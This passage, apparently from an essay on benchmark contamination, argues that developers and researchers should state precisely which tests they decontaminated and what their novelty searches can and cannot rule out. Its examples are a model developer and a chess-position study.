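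A developer that says it removed test items from its training data should also name the tests. *K2-Horizon* scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports, leaving any matches for the other 190 in place.

The chess study shows how much a careful statement changes. In their abstract, Pleiss and colleagues call their least familiar positions "completely novel", but in an appendix they acknowledge that they can't strictly rule out that some were in the training data. A more accurate version would be:

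None of the 500 randomly generated positions occurred in the Lichess Masters database, which in 2025 held more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The search was only for exact matches, and its recall is untested. The database leaves out online games, puzzles and games between engines, any of which could have been in the training data. Even without the search, random placement on crowded boards makes an earlier copy of the exact position extremely unlikely, though near matches are possible.

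Pleiss and colleagues would still have to add the exact search date and each model's cutoff date. They have put the positions online, so the statement would hold only for models whose developers finished collecting training data before they did so.
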